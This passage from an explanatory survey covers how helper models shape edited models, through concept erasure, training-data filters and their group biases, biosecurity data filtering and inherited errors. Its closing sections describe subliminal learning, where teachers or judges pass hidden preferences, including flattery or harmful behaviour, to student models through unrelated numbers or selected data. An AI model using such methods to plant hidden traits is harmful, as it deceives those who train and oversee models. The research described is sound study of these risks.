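The overall error rate of feature descriptions is unknown, partly because nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare them with. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different language models often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and that researchers typically check only about a hundred features by hand. That is at most about 0.6% of the features in an autoencoder, which usually has between 16,384 and 262,144.

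A description can also be accurate but incomplete. Some features respond to several unrelated patterns, and *SAGE* (2025) found that methods which write a description in a single attempt often miss this. SAGE instead has a language model propose several explanations, test them on new texts and revise them. A feature may also have effects that can't be seen in the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore describes features by what they make the model say, and found that combining these descriptions with ones based on activating texts worked best. PISCES uses only a feature's effect on output, which is more relevant to an edit, but its word lists are less reliable in a model's early layers.

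### Letting the edited model classify its own knowledge

Erasure of Language Memory needs neither a gate nor named features. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, have the original model read a text about the target with two different introductions. One presents the text as the work of an expert on the subject, and the other as the work of a novice. Words that are more likely after the expert introduction probably reveal knowledge of the target, so the method makes them less likely:

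new(word) ∝ old(word) × [old(word, novice) / old(word, expert)]^η

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1, and η sets the strength of the edit. With η = 1 and invented probabilities, the next word after "Harry's best friend is" might change like this:

| Next word | Original | Novice | Expert | Original × novice / expert | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
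| Ron | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tom | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Training then adjusts a small set of added weights until the edited model gives the new probabilities without either introduction. A second term in the training objective preserves the original predictions on a retain set. Smaller models also need a third term to keep their writing fluent.

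ELM doesn't need an outside model to supply replacement words, whereas Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4. ELM also removed more knowledge in a direct comparison on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, where guessing would score 25%. The original Llama-2-7B scored 66.4%, the model edited with GPT-4's dictionary 58.6% and the one edited with ELM 38.3%. ELM also preserved slightly more general knowledge. On a test of hazardous biology, ELM reduced Llama-3-8B's score from 71.2% to 33.3%, while RMU reduced it to 49.4%.

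The method avoids a helper's errors about the target, but not the edited model's own. If the edited model wrongly associates a harmless fact with experts on the target, the formula suppresses that fact too. The formula also fails to suppress some real knowledge of the target. Even a novice probably knows that Harry Potter is a wizard, so "wizard" may be equally likely after both introductions. In that case the ratio is 1, and the formula doesn't reduce the word's probability.

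People also still choose the data. Gandikota and colleagues used 3,000 excerpts from the Harry Potter novels and 5,000 texts on hazardous biology, and the formula acts only on what these texts cover. The retain set matters just as much, because without it another model, Zephyr-7B, scored 23.6% on general knowledge, about the level of guessing, compared with 56.6% for the full method. Even with a retain set, scores on closely related safe subjects fell slightly.

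It is less clear how much knowledge ELM removes. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the edited model's internal activity, and these identified the right answers only about as often as chance. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, however, further training restored 85% of the original accuracy in Gemma and all of it in Llama. They gave ELM only the Wikipedia article on each concept as its forget set, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, a classifier's failure to find an answer is evidently weak proof that the answer is gone. Gandikota and colleagues also tested only English, so the knowledge may still be available in other languages.

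## Deciding which training data matter

All the methods so far change a model that has already learned something. Developers can also influence what a model learns by choosing its training data, since a model trained without a subject has little to forget about it later. Web datasets contain billions of pages, too many for people to read, so developers rely on quality filters, which often copy a language model's judgments. That language model is the helper, and the model trained on the remaining pages is the edited model.

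The effects of filtering training data are harder to see than the effects of editing a model. A developer can compare an edited model with the original, but a model trained on filtered data has no original unless the developer also trains one on the unfiltered data.

### How FineWeb-Edu chose its pages

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, made many such comparisons. They trained more than 70 small models to test their choices in building FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When they removed duplicates across the whole archive, only about a tenth of one snapshot from 2013 was left, and surprisingly, a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the pages they had removed.

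They then selected the most educational 1.3 trillion tokens, which they called FineWeb-Edu, in three steps:

1. The language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A small classifier learned to predict these scores. It multiplies each coordinate of a page's embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results.
3. The classifier scored all of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept every page with at least a 3.

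The small classifier was necessary because running Llama on 15 trillion tokens would have taken far too much computation. Even the classifier took 6,000 hours of processor time.

Llama followed a rubric that adds one point at a time, from the first for some basic information on an educational topic to the fifth for outstanding teaching material for young pupils. Penedo and colleagues aimed the rubric at school-level knowledge because they did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as summaries of research papers. The score therefore measures usefulness in a school, and an excellent page on advanced mathematics can miss points for being too difficult.

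The classifier's selection matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82% on 50,000 pages held back for testing. F1 is high here only when the classifier selects most of the pages Llama would select and few others, so the score doesn't show whether Llama's judgments were good.

### How a small bias removes many pages

The dataset's size depends heavily on the threshold. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum score of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's tokens, and a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, about four times as many. Because so much text scores near the cut-off, small scoring errors can affect a large share of the dataset.

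To estimate roughly how much, suppose the scores before rounding follow a bell curve. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports an average score of 1.19 for 100,000 FineWeb pages, so we can give the curve that mean and a standard deviation of 0.96. Because of rounding, a page needs only 2.5 to count as a 3. The curve puts 8.6% of pages above 2.5 and 37.3% above 1.5. The actual thresholds of 3 and 2 keep 8.7% and 36% of the tokens, so the curve is close enough for an estimate.

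Now suppose the classifier scores one kind of page 0.3 points too low, perhaps because of its style:

| Minimum score | Pages kept with correct scores (%) | Pages kept with scores 0.3 too low (%) | Share of deserving pages lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.3 | 26.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 59 |

Scoring pages 0.3 points too low is an error of only 6% of the five-point scale, but at FineWeb-Edu's threshold it removes nearly half of the pages that should have passed. Most passing pages score only slightly above the minimum, so a small deduction can exclude them. The same error removes a larger share of qualifying pages when the threshold is higher.

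### Wikipedia style and other shortcuts

A shift of 0.3 is realistic, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz produced one by changing only the style of the pages. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite the 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it rose in each of 26 subject areas. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, by 0.41 and 0.43.

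According to their summary, about 7% of the pages would go from failing the FineWeb-Edu classifier to passing it. Their detailed results give 6% for this classifier and just over 7% for one of Nvidia's. The bell curve also predicts about 6%, since raising every score by 0.3 increases the share of pages that pass from 8.6% to 14.6%. This change is large relative to the share of FineWeb that the filter normally keeps, which is only about 9%.

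One page, a personal review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, scored 0.52 before the rewrite and 2.76 after it. The new score rounds to 3, which would put the page in the dataset. An invitation to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code was already clearly educational, and its score hardly changed.

The rubric requires part of this, since its descriptions of the second to fifth points include coherence or writing style, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher. That does not explain the tea review, which teaches pupils nothing in either version. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so it is unclear whether admitting them would do any harm. Some developers rewrite weak pages in this style to make better training data.

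The classifier may score pages generously partly because it learned from Llama. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students score each of 100 pages with the same rubric. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a later Llama model's. But the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) are more positive about language models as judges. They trained 15 people to use the FineWeb-Edu rubric and collected three scores for each of 511 pages. The training was essential because some people in a pilot study had misunderstood the written instructions. Several language models ranked the pages in much the same order as the people did. Small classifiers that learned from the best of these models agreed with people slightly better than the models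 themselves did.

These results are compatible because Ali and colleagues compared rankings, while the students' test compared scores. A model that scores every page 0.77 too high still ranks the pages in the right order. Developers could therefore keep a fixed share of the highest-ranked pages instead of every page above a fixed score. Similarly, a ranking of similar concepts transfers between models better than a distance threshold does. This doesn't help if a model underrates only one style or group, because the ranking is then wrong too.

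Other filters have learned different shortcuts. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. The OpenOrca texts were shorter than the web pages, so the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores. This preference disappeared only when the web pages in its training data were also short. A classifier trained with a different reference collection had no such preference. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from Llama's scores instead of a reference collection, so it does not necessarily favour short pages.

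### Why filtered data work

Many filters work like the OpenOrca classifier. A developer chooses a high-quality reference collection, trains a classifier to distinguish it from web pages, and keeps the pages that look most like the collection. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the filtered data's resemblance to the reference texts only partly explains why these filters succeed.

If the classifier works perfectly, a page's score is:

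score = P(reference) / [P(reference) + P(web)]

The two probabilities measure how common such a page is in the reference texts and on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4 in a million reference texts and 2 in a million web pages, so its score is 4/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67. A second kind makes up 1 in a million reference texts and 0.1 in a million web pages, so its score is 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. The second kind ranks higher although it is four times rarer in the reference texts. A page's score rises when it is less typical of the web, as well as when it is more typical of the reference texts.

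Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections of web data. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose. However, when the reference was OpenOrca or one other collection, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. Predictions worsened mainly for the reference texts that most resembled ordinary web pages. They kept improving for the least web-like texts, which were also the closest to the science questions.

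In another experiment, they used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of the web as a new reference collection, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the new collection to filter the web again, and a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%.

The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages. Very high scores may be a weaker sign of quality than they seem. In one comparison, a model trained on pages with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than a model trained on those pages did, possibly because the average pages were more varied.

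### How much training filters save

The benefits of filtering are large. Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and the FineWeb model scored 33%. Guessing would score 25%, so the first model beat guessing by 12 points and the second by 8. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57% and the FineWeb model 46%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next best public dataset needed about 300 billion, or eight times as many.

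More recent projects report similar savings. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) cites OLMo 3, a model that matched Qwen-3 32B with about one-sixth of the training tokens, and BeyondWeb, a project that made training 7.7 times faster. Filtering probably explains only part of these savings, because OLMo 3 and Qwen-3 are different models from different developers, and BeyondWeb rewrites documents as well as choosing them.

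Better filters can also keep text that cruder ones discard. When Ali and colleagues used their small classifiers instead of the usual hand-written rules, they kept more of the data and trained better models in several European languages.

Still, the tests in these experiments favour certain kinds of knowledge. FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives school material high scores, and ARC consists of school questions, so a large gain on ARC is expected. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise, because stricter filtering did not help as much on tests of everyday common sense. FineWeb-Edu also has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. A developer building a travel assistant might therefore prefer the unfiltered pages.

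Idahl and colleagues argue that a single score mixes up too many qualities. They trained small language models to label each page with 18 properties, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and the regions it concerns. A developer can then select for careful reasoning without also selecting for a textbook style. This makes the developer's choices more visible, but another model still judges each page. Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against those of Gemini 3 Pro, so the check would not reveal errors that their models share with Gemini.

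### Whose pictures and words disappear

Filters can also remove some groups' data more often than others'. CLIP filtering, an early example, compares the CLIP embeddings of an image and its caption and discards the pair if they are not similar enough. Developers used it to build LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. CLIP therefore influenced what Stable Diffusion learned, even before researchers used CLIP to guide concept erasure.

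Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for dataset design. As in DataComp, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, and they compared how often the filter kept data about different groups. Nobody had recorded who appeared in the images, so they searched captions for identity words, used Amazon's face-analysis software and looked at each website's country domain.

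The filter removed captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words. It also removed more data from non-Western websites. It kept 48% of pairs with English captions, compared with 30% overall, which is unsurprising because CLIP had learned from English captions.

Among about 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, the difference was 63.9%. These figures imply that the filter kept about 24.8% of the images labelled female and 28.6% of those labelled male. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter made an existing imbalance worse.

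Images of older women passed the filter less often than images of older men, while images of younger men passed less often than images of younger women. When Hong and colleagues used CLIP to estimate race, images associated with Black people passed most often, followed by those associated with white people and then Asian people. Face-analysis software makes mistakes, and some groups' images may come from websites with better captions. The audit shows what this filter removed in 2024, but it doesn't establish that a person's identity caused the removal, and newer filters may behave differently.

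Text filters have similar problems. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training datasets for African American Language, the variety of English that about 80% of African Americans speak, and found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a strictly filtered comparison, the figure was 0.0009%, compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb.

On the bell curve above, these pages would have to score about 1.4 points below average to produce a drop this steep. A bias against their style probably doesn't explain all of that, since rewriting pages in Wikipedia style changed the average score by only 0.3 points. Many of the pages are probably song lyrics or casual posts, which would get low educational scores in any variety of English.

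Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on web text in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American text. The two groups of texts covered different subjects, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of language from that of subject. Most of the filters favored transcripts of natural African American speech over tweets and song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

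The counts are uncertain because the program that identified the language makes many mistakes. Native speakers found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents they checked from one dataset, and some of the errors came from names such as "Lil Wayne". They thought 51% of the texts that did have such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the language in advertising. Loosening a filter would bring back more of these imitations along with the genuine texts.

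### Filters against harmful text

Developers also use filters to remove abuse and pornography, and these affect groups differently from quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers did not publish enough detail for others to repeat their filtering. They then tested seven filters on web pages that mention real people. They looked up each person's gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western ones. The table gives the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed:

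| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The two harm filters removed women more often than men, partly because they target sexual content. The two quality filters removed men more often. The Western women removed most often by the harm filters were pornographic actors, although this was not among the most common occupations of Western women in the data. A developer may well want to remove those pages. But the banned words can also appear on pages about health or crimes against women, and a word list would remove those pages too.

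Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those the other filters had marked as harmful, so harmful text was slightly more concentrated in its output than in its input. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones.

### From missing data to a changed model

Hong and colleagues, Deas and colleagues, and Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered data. Their audits therefore show that filters remove some groups' data more often, but not that the resulting models treat those groups worse. A model might learn enough from the remaining examples, or a developer might add other data later. To measure the effect, researchers need to train models that differ only in the filter.

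Penedo and colleagues came close to this when they tested their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models on texts from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better than the FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting Twitter AAE, a collection of tweets for research on African American English. The worse result on Twitter AAE matches the loss of African American Language from the dataset.

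The dialect itself may not have been responsible. The FineWeb-Edu model was also worse at predicting Reddit and the forums 4chan and Gab, so it may have trouble with casual online writing in general. The filter removed both African American tweets and extremist forums, and a single educational score gives no way to keep the tweets while removing the forums.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the source of dialect differences at each stage of a model's development, using pairs of texts with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English. The African American English versions were harder to predict for all nine models tested, which came from three families. The average difference was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, or about 75% higher perplexity. On reasoning problems, switching to African American English reduced accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while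 typing errors and translations into other languages reduced it by at most 1.23 points.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap is how models split text into tokens, since African American English produced slightly more tokens per word. But when Yang split every prompt into single characters, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. Changing the tokenization after training did not fix the gap, so at least part of it must come from what the models had learned.

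Yang then compared the gradients that different texts produce. Gradients from two versions of the same problem in different dialects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English, even though the two versions should teach a model nearly the same thing. Deleting 15% of a text's characters had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

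This suggests that a model can't easily transfer what it learns from standard English to African American English. If so, removing text in African American English matters more, because other text is a poor replacement. The models may still have recognized the shared meaning, however. The unrelated problems came from the same tests and were probably worded similarly. In the unlearning experiments on names and birth dates, similar wording could make gradients similar even when the subjects differed.

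The later stages of training did not correct the difference. Yang tested ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Eight had a measurable preference for one dialect, but which one depended on the type of problem. They favoured standard English on programming problems, for example, and African American English on logic and planning.

Yang did not train any models or compare filters, so these results can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering. African American English was already scarce in the unfiltered web data. A direct test of the filter's effect would train one model on a set of web pages and another on the same set after filtering, then give both Yang's paired texts. Data that a helper selects or generates can also pass on the helper's traits in ways that reading the data would not reveal.

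### Keeping a subject out of a model

A filter can also remove pages because of their subject, however well written they are. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this approach to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of language models. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a classifier to choose which of those to remove. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter, to measure its effect directly.

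Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subject and left their scores on unrelated tests about the same. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than existing defences added after training. By contrast, after PISCES had erased a concept from a finished model, further training restored more than half of the original accuracy. The two tests used different subjects and amounts of text, but it makes sense that restoring erased knowledge is easier than teaching a model something it never learned.

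Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A chatbot with access to a search engine might therefore find what was removed from its training data.

The result also depends on how accurately the filter identifies relevant documents, and even an accurate classifier can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly removing 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. If the classifier checks only documents that match a word list, and 5% of the harmless ones match, the same error rate removes only about 500 harmless documents. But the word list may miss dangerous documents that use unusual terms, and the classifier never checks those.

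Nearly all of the 500 remaining mistakes would contain the suspicious terms, so they would mostly come from subjects such as virology, vaccine research and public health. A general knowledge test might not detect the loss because it has few questions on these subjects. To find out whether the filter removed too much, a developer would need to test the model on harmless questions from the fields closest to the removed field.

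## Does the edited model inherit the helper's errors?

An inherited error is a fault in the edited model that would be absent if the helper had judged correctly. A language model trained on filtered text may know too little about vaccines because the classifier wrongly removed harmless pages about them, or because the web never had many good pages on the subject. Only the first is an inherited error. The cause can also be unclear when an edit goes wrong. When erasing the Joker also removed Batman, both the helper's list and the generator's own associations were plausible causes.

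### Separating three causes of damage

The definition compares what happened with what would have happened, so testing it takes two edits that differ only in the helper's judgments:

inherited error = score with a correct map − score with the helper's map

Suppose images of the English setter pass a classifier's test 95% of the time before anyone erases the English springer, 85% after an edit with a correct map, and 70% after the same edit with the helper's map. The setter's pass rate falls by 25 percentage points in the last case, but only 15 of those come from the helper's errors. The edit would have lowered the rate by the other 10 even with a correct map.

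Those 10 points may come from the editing algorithm, which may change the weights more than it needs to. They may also come from entanglement, if the generator represents setters and springers so similarly that no edit could remove one without harming the other. Trying another algorithm with the same correct map helps separate these causes. If a gentler algorithm leaves the setter at 92%, the original algorithm caused at least 7 of the 10 points, and entanglement accounts for at most 3.

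The causes can also interact. A wrong entry on an erase list might do harm only in a generator that already associates that entry with the concept being erased. The comparison counts that harm as inherited, so its result may not hold for another generator. Some judgments, such as whether airport terminals should disappear along with aeroplanes, have no correct answer until the developer decides.

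### The argument in four premises

The claim that edited models take over their helpers' mistakes depends on four premises:

1. The helper errs systematically.
2. Its errors alter the edit's objective or its data.
3. The edited model follows the altered objective or data.
4. No later step corrects the result.

Each premise may fail. The errors may be random, someone may screen the helper's suggestions, the edited model's own associations may outweigh them, or an evaluation may catch the fault. Each of these probably holds for some errors and not others. Suppose a helper makes 100 wrong judgments. If screening removes 40, the edited model follows half of the remaining 60, and tests catch half of the 30 resulting faults, 15 faults remain.

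### Why sharing one helper matters

Whether an error is random or systematic matters little for a single edit. If the helper lists the cocker spaniel by mistake, the developer loses it either way. The distinction matters more when one helper guides many edits, because independent errors tend to average out and shared errors don't.

Let each edit have an error that is positive if it removes too much and negative if it removes too little. Suppose the errors average zero in the long run, each has variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean error:

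variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With s² = 1, the results are:

| Number of edits | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.301 |

When r is 0.3, averaging over a hundred edits reduces error about as much as averaging over three independent ones, and more edits hardly help. Dividing the hundred edits equally among ten helpers would reduce the variance to 0.037 if the helpers' errors were independent of each other. They may not be, since many language models learn from similar text.

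Sharing a helper makes edits more likely to fail together, but the formula does not imply that it makes any single edit worse, because each error still has variance s². One advantage of sharing is that a single correction can repair many edits. For example, the instructions required ChatGPT-o1 to find 15 descriptions of every celebrity, including Tom Cruise, so relaxing that requirement could improve all the lists.

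The value 0.3 is only an illustration, but helpers' errors clearly have patterns. ChatGPT-o1 repeated its sequence of ratings for different targets, SELECT kept choosing Lupita Nyong'o as an anchor, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier favoured Wikipedia's style whatever the subject. This makes systematic error the best supported of the four premises, although the size of the correlation is uncertain.

### What screening can miss

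Some of the helper's errors never reach the edit. If a judge is too lenient with every page, selecting pages by rank cancels the error, and test images can reveal a poor anchor, such as "chapel" for "church". Random errors that get through, such as the noise in CRCE's certainty ratings, may do little harm.

Screening usually covers only what the helper proposed. If a helper lists 12 of a dog's 15 closest relatives and adds three wrong entries, a careful reviewer can delete the wrong ones without noticing that three relatives are missing.

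Screening one item at a time can also miss a small bias spread over many acceptable choices. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples pushes a model 0.02 units in one direction, plus a random push with a standard deviation of 1. The small pushes add up to 200 units, while the random ones typically add up to about 100, because their total grows only with the square root of their number. In a sample of 100 examples, the small pushes add up to only 2 units and the random ones typically to about 10, so a reviewer who read the sample would probably miss the bias even though the full dataset would move the model.

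### The helper's list and the model's own associations

Some edits clearly follow the helper. Bui and colleagues' anchor search erased far less with ChatGPT's suggestions than with ImageNet's class names. The generator and the search method stayed the same, so this comes close to the comparison the definition requires. But the question was partly at fault, because Bui and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for things that resemble the target. Language models can follow a replacement just as literally; for example, one gave Dany Robin's birth name as Donald Trump's.

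In other edits the helper's choice matters much less. An editor that rotates the weights erased objects nearly as well with random anchors as with carefully chosen ones. If a generator ties Gotham City closely to Batman, a better list for the Joker might not have protected Batman. So whether the edited model inherits the helper's errors depends on the editor, the concept and the kind of error.

### AligNet and its uncorrected teacher

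The closest test of a corrected map comes from a project that deliberately transferred one. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to make vision models judge similarity more as people do. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) illustrate how the judgements differ with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

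The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. The researchers took SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, and fitted a linear correction to its embeddings using 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by people. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The practical ceiling is 66.7%, because people also disagree with each other.
2. This corrected teacher judged ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs. Each set had two pictures from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another.
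3. Other vision models, the students, learned to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher gives each pair in a set a probability of being the most similar pair:

probability of a pair = exp(its similarity) / (sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs)

Suppose the corrected teacher gives fox and cat a similarity of 2, fox and starfish 1, and cat and starfish 0. The starfish then has a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the cat 24% and the fox 9%. If an uncorrected teacher swapped the first two similarities, the student would learn with the same confidence that the cat is the odd one out.

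Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the procedure with both versions of the teacher. They tested the students on sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, and counted how often each model chose the same odd one out as most people did:

| Model | Before training (%) | After the uncorrected teacher (%) | After the corrected teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
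| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| An ordinary image classifier | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| The teacher itself | – | 50.2 | 68.0 |

DINOv2 started with a better map than the uncorrected teacher's but ended with one about as poor as the teacher's. If the human choices count as correct, its inherited error is 68.6 − 49.4 = 19.2 points. Across all seven students, the choice of teacher made a difference of about 8 to 19 points. This is strong evidence that a model can inherit another model's weaknesses along with its knowledge.

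However, the students did more than copy the teacher. The ordinary classifier gained 20 points from the uncorrected teacher and finished above it, so a flawed teacher can still improve a model whose own sense of similarity is worse. The choice of pictures may explain this result, since sets built from clusters emphasise broad groups even when the teacher judges some of those groups badly.

The corrected teacher also improved the students' accuracy on other tests. When the students had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

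But the correction may pass on human faults. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments contain contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore the context of a comparison. The training also did not clearly improve similarity judgments among fruits, furniture or vegetables, possibly because the human data contained fewer of them. The students also became much more alike, with scores on broad categories ranging from 35% to 57% before training and from 66% to 69% afterwards. Models that learn from one teacher probably make more of the same mistakes, which would increase the correlation r between them.

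AligNet transfers much more than a typical guided edit. It replaces much of a model's map using millions of judgments, whereas CRCE uses 30 entries per target and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. The AligNet result shows that inheritance can be large, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much harm a few wrong entries would do.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

A helper might also pass on traits that have nothing to do with its task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than such numbers. A student model trained on the remaining answers sometimes names the cat as its favourite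 animal, although the training data never mention animals.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. One student learned a preference for wolves while its training prompts began with the usual introduction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." It then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals with that introduction but 12.9% without it, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect also appeared only with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the model's weights. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, where rank is the number of directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix.

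Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. They chose the best learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalties that kept a high-rank student's changes small and more varied data both strengthened the transfer. They suggest that such limits favour simple solutions. A general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than thousands of separate adjustments.

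This matters for editing because many editing methods use a small set of added weights or penalise changes to the original ones. Developers use these restrictions to limit side effects, but in these experiments the restrictions made one side effect stronger. The same may not happen in concept erasure, which has a different objective and much less data.

Transfer through numbers is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different ones. ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion share no base model, so a hidden preference is unlikely to pass between them this way. But any editor can act on a wrong word in an erase list, whatever its base model, so visible mistakes are the greater concern in guided editing.

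### Preferences passed on by selection alone

Several experiments from 2026 show that a filter can pass on a hidden preference even though it writes nothing itself. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model instructed to love cats then ranked them. The sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction was labelled as preferred, and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for cats by 5.47 points relative to training on a neutral judge's labels. Swapping the preferred and rejected sequences lowered it by 7.87 points. The reversal is good evidence that the judge's choices caused the change. However, the effect was weaker for pandas, and the judge and student were copies of the same model.

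Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, applied a similar idea to ordinary collections of preferred and rejected answers. They score each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to respond in Spanish, increases a model's preference for the better answer:

score = [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)] with the instruction − [the same difference] without it

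If the difference is 4 with the instruction and 2 without it, the score is 2. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made a student respond in Spanish even though the original data contained no Spanish. As in the earlier example of small pushes, each pair is only slightly related to the trait, but the selected pairs all push the student in the same direction.

These effects also passed between different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same transfer with data selected for flattery or harmful behaviour, which changed several student models more than random subsets did. A shared base model therefore matters less for this kind of selection than for number sequences.

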